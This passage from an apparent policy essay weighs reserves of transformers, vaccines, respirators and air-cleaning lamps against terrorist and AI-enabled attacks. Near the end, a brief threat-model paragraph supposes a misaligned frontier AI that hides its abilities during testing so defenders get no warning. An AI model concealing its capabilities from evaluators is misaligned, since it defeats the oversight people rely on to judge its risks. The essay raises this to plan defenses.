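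| Program | What members get | When they can use it | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program | Transformers that other members must share | After an act of terrorism and a presidential emergency declaration | 57 equipment owners |
| SpareConnect | Contacts at other utilities, who may agree to help | Emergencies and unusual failures | 120 equipment owners |
| RESTORE | Help in finding and replacing equipment | Disasters or attacks that cut off customers or threaten grid stability | 18 companies |
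| Grid Assurance | Equipment in secure warehouses, with transport already planned | Attacks, including cyberattacks, and natural disasters | 31 companies |

The strongest obligation to share transformers applies in the fewest cases, because it depends on an attack counting as terrorism. Officials might take weeks to establish who was behind an attack, and an attack by an AI might not clearly qualify. Members could remove that doubt by rewriting the agreement, without buying more transformers.

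Most small utilities do not take part in these programs, and none of the cooperatives or municipal utilities that GAO interviewed did. Some worried about the cost and paperwork, and others had never heard of the programs. A large transformer can cost $10 million, and regulators may not let a utility charge its customers for one that sits unused. Transport adds to the cost. One utility paid more than $400,000 to move a transformer about 275 miles.

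A national reserve could cover small utilities, but most of the people GAO interviewed saw problems with it. It would need many types of transformer and several storage sites, and after a large attack somebody would have to decide which utilities went without. Government orders would also lengthen the wait for new transformers, as large data-center orders do. The APPA, which represents public utilities, surveyed its members in spring 2026 and found large transformers among the equipment most often in short supply. A reserve of 50 transformers could cost $500 million, before storage and transport.

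Some proposals try to avoid this. In 2024, NIAC, the council that advises the president on infrastructure, suggested a "virtual reserve" in which the government would act as a buyer of last resort for transformers. Utility Dive reports that the government would probably sell them when prices were high, which would smooth the industry's booms and slumps. That would suit manufacturers, but the government would accumulate few spares during a long shortage.

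*The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid* (Giamo, 2026) proposes a reserve of grid equipment funded by a loan from the federal Export-Import Bank. It would be modeled on Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals announced in February 2026. Utilities, data centers and manufacturers would pay for guaranteed access and could take equipment for everyday use if they replaced it, which would keep the stock current. But replacing a transformer could take more than two years, and the reserve would be short until then.

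Congress has concentrated on production instead. A bill introduced on December 1, 2026 would give tax credits for making transformers, their parts and the steel used in them in the United States, according to U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Kelly, Beyer Introduce “Powering America Act” to Strengthen Nation’s Electrical Grid* (2026). The bill would not create a reserve, but more production would make one easier to fill later.

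### Vaccines in storage

In January 2026, the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India agreed to create the largest reserve so far of an experimental vaccine against Rift Valley fever, a disease that people catch mainly from infected animals and mosquitoes. The institute would make up to 100,000 doses, according to CEPI's *Oxford University enters into licensing arrangement with Serum Institute of India*. The plan was to use 10,000 in a trial during an outbreak in Senegal and Mauritania and store the rest. CEPI is contributing up to $3.5 million, or about $35 a dose if the institute makes all 100,000.

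The vaccine has passed only early safety trials, so doctors can give the stored doses only in further trials. The reserve lets responders skip production at the start of the next emergency, but they still have to complete testing, which is now the slowest stage before authorization. The time saved may be modest, since the Serum Institute filled 12,000 vials within 16 days of receiving the ingredients. A reserve would save more time if researchers also had an approved trial plan ready.

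A stockpiled, approved vaccine can go to the public at once, but only if someone replaces doses as they expire. The United States once held about 20 million doses of Jynneos, a smallpox vaccine that also works against the related disease mpox. Nearly all of them had expired by the time mpox began spreading there in May 2022, and the national stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses in the country. More were in Denmark, where the manufacturer is based, and American clinics ran short for weeks.

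### Respirators

An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 percent of the particles that are hardest to catch, whichever pathogen they carry. In early 2020, the U.S. national stockpile held about 12 million usable respirators, or about 0.3 percent of the 3.5 billion that officials estimated the country would need in a severe pandemic. The government had handed out about 85 million during the 2009 flu pandemic and had never fully replaced them.

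Expired stock was a problem elsewhere too. California had 21 million respirators past their expiry date. Ontario bought about 55 million after the 2003 SARS outbreak, let most expire, and began destroying them before COVID-19 arrived. Some of that waste was avoidable. When American researchers tested almost 4,000 stored respirators, many past their expiry date, about 98 percent still met the standards for filtration and breathing resistance. However, old straps can fail, leaving the respirator too loose to seal against the face.

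Hospitals can keep a small stock fresh by using the oldest respirators first. If they use 30 million a year and a respirator lasts five years in storage, they can rotate 150 million this way. A stock of 3.5 billion is far too large for that, and about 700 million would expire every year. Replacing them at a dollar each would cost the government $700 million a year.

Reusable respirators with replaceable filters avoid much of this cost. Giving one to each of 50 million essential workers would cost about $1.5 billion, at an assumed price of $30 each. Workers could take them home before any emergency, so distribution would also be finished in advance.

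A good filter does not guarantee fewer infections. In a trial at American clinics, published in 2019, health workers wore either N95s or ordinary medical masks when they were near patients. The flu rate per season was 8.2 percent with N95s and 7.2 percent with medical masks, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the infected workers may have caught flu when they were wearing neither. If a well-fitted respirator cuts the particles a worker inhales to a tenth, but the worker wears it for only half of the risky time, total exposure falls by just 45 percent. Essential workers in a severe pandemic would have a stronger reason to keep their respirators on, but the trial is a reason not to rely on laboratory figures.

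### Cleaner air

Filters and germicidal lamps require less of the people they protect. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light, usually at a wavelength of 222 nanometers, that damages microbes but barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eyes. In a 2022 experiment, researchers released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber whose ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Five far-UVC lamps lowered the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4 percent. To get the same result from ventilation alone, the room would have needed another 184 air changes an hour, since

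1 − 3/(3 + 184) = 98.4 percent.

In a 2024 experiment, far-UVC reduced infectious virus by more than 99 percent in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages. Filters have done less in comparable tests. When U.S. government researchers simulated a meeting with one infected person, two portable air cleaners cut the others' exposure by up to 65 percent, or 90 percent if everyone also wore a mask.

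These experiments measured microbes or particles in the air, and there is much less evidence about infections. The best-known result comes from Pennsylvania schools during a measles epidemic in 1941. About 13 percent of susceptible children caught measles where older germicidal lamps shone above their heads, compared with about 54 percent elsewhere. That is roughly the fourfold reduction Buterin hopes cleaner air will bring. But a later trial in rural New York found little benefit, probably in part because the children also rode together on school buses. In Georgia in late 2020, COVID-19 rates were 39 percent lower in elementary schools that had improved their ventilation, though those schools may have been more careful in other ways.

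Nobody has equipped a whole city with far-UVC lamps and measured the effect on infections. Researchers also need more data on how years of exposure affect people, and on the ozone the lamps produce, which can irritate the lungs and has to be ventilated away. Lamps and filters do little for two people talking face to face, because one inhales the other's breath before the equipment can clean it.

Installing the lamps would take years. American commercial buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor space, so if one lamp covers 250 square feet, they need about 390 million lamps. If manufacturers made 1 million in the first year and doubled output annually, they would have made enough for the busiest tenth of the space in the sixth year and for all of it in the ninth. Production would be the main constraint, since at an hour per lamp, 20,000 electricians could equip the busiest tenth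 in about a year. Portable filters are quicker to install because anyone can plug them in, and people can build a useful one from a household fan and furnace filters for about $100.

### The adaptation buffer

Whether defenders have years to prepare depends partly on who the attacker is. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) describes an "adaptation buffer" between when the most advanced AI models first gain a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. The first model with the ability may be very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner therefore thinks that governments cannot keep such AI from terrorists forever and should use the interval to prepare, for example by stockpiling protective equipment. This fits an earlier framework in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues,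 2024), which aims to reduce the harm that a given AI ability does once it has spread to a given extent.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) says that models anyone can download have trailed the most advanced ones by about eight months, or 35 weeks, which is longer than the 114-day software cycle calculated earlier. But a utility that ordered spare transformers on the first day of that lag would wait 128 weeks for them, so by the formula *C* − *h* it would be exposed for 93 weeks.

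Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the release of dangerous abilities and forecasting them sooner. A forecast one year ahead would reduce the 93 weeks to 41. But Ee and Kraprayoon point out that delays also hold back useful products and make it harder for outsiders to check AI companies' claims. They add that a buffer is worthless if nobody uses it, and compare an unused buffer to China's COVID-19 policy, which kept the virus out for about two years but left many elderly people poorly vaccinated when it ended.

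Toner excludes AI takeover from the argument and is less confident that adaptation would work there. A terrorist has to wait for a dangerous ability to spread, but a misaligned frontier AI would be the first to have it. The danger could begin inside the company before any release, and according to Lawfare, some of the most serious future risks may come from such internal use. If the AI also hid its abilities during testing, *h* could be zero or negative.

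Defenders might still have some warning, because an AI that can explain laboratory work to a novice may still be years from running a laboratory or surviving without people. Respirators and filters protect against attacks by both terrorists and AI, so defenders who started preparing for terrorists when AI could first teach novices would have this equipment in place by the time an AI could attack on its own.

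### Attacks nobody prepared for

The main objection to reserves is that they cover only the attacks people foresaw, and an intelligent attacker can look for others. Partial protection against many attacks can therefore be more useful than complete protection against one. Suppose three possible attacks have a 50, 40 and 30 percent chance of success. A perfect reserve against the first lowers the attacker's best chance only to 40 percent, because the attacker switches to the second. A protection that halves the chance of all three lowers the attacker's best chance to 25 percent.

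The Bundibugyo outbreak shows that a stockpile made for one virus may not work against a related one. CEPI reports that health and other frontline workers were due to get 50,000 doses of Ervebo, the existing Ebola vaccine, although nobody knew whether it would protect them. Past research on the whole virus family was more useful, since it gave developers designs to start from. The smallpox vaccine did happen to work against mpox, which is caused by a related virus.

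Even broad protections have gaps that an attacker could look for. Filters and respirators, for example, don't stop diseases spread by mosquito bites. A warehouse full of spares may also become a target. Spreading the stock over several sites reduces that danger but makes the stock more expensive to guard.

Stockpiled materials are more flexible than finished equipment because the same electrical steel can go into many different transformers. Giamo's reserve would also hold inputs for manufacturers. But a utility with a stock of steel still waits about a year for a transformer, whereas a finished spare that fits could be running in six weeks. Finished spares therefore make the most sense for the few sites whose loss people could not tolerate for a year, while materials, mobile substations and adaptable vaccine factories make the most sense for attacks that defenders cannot predict.
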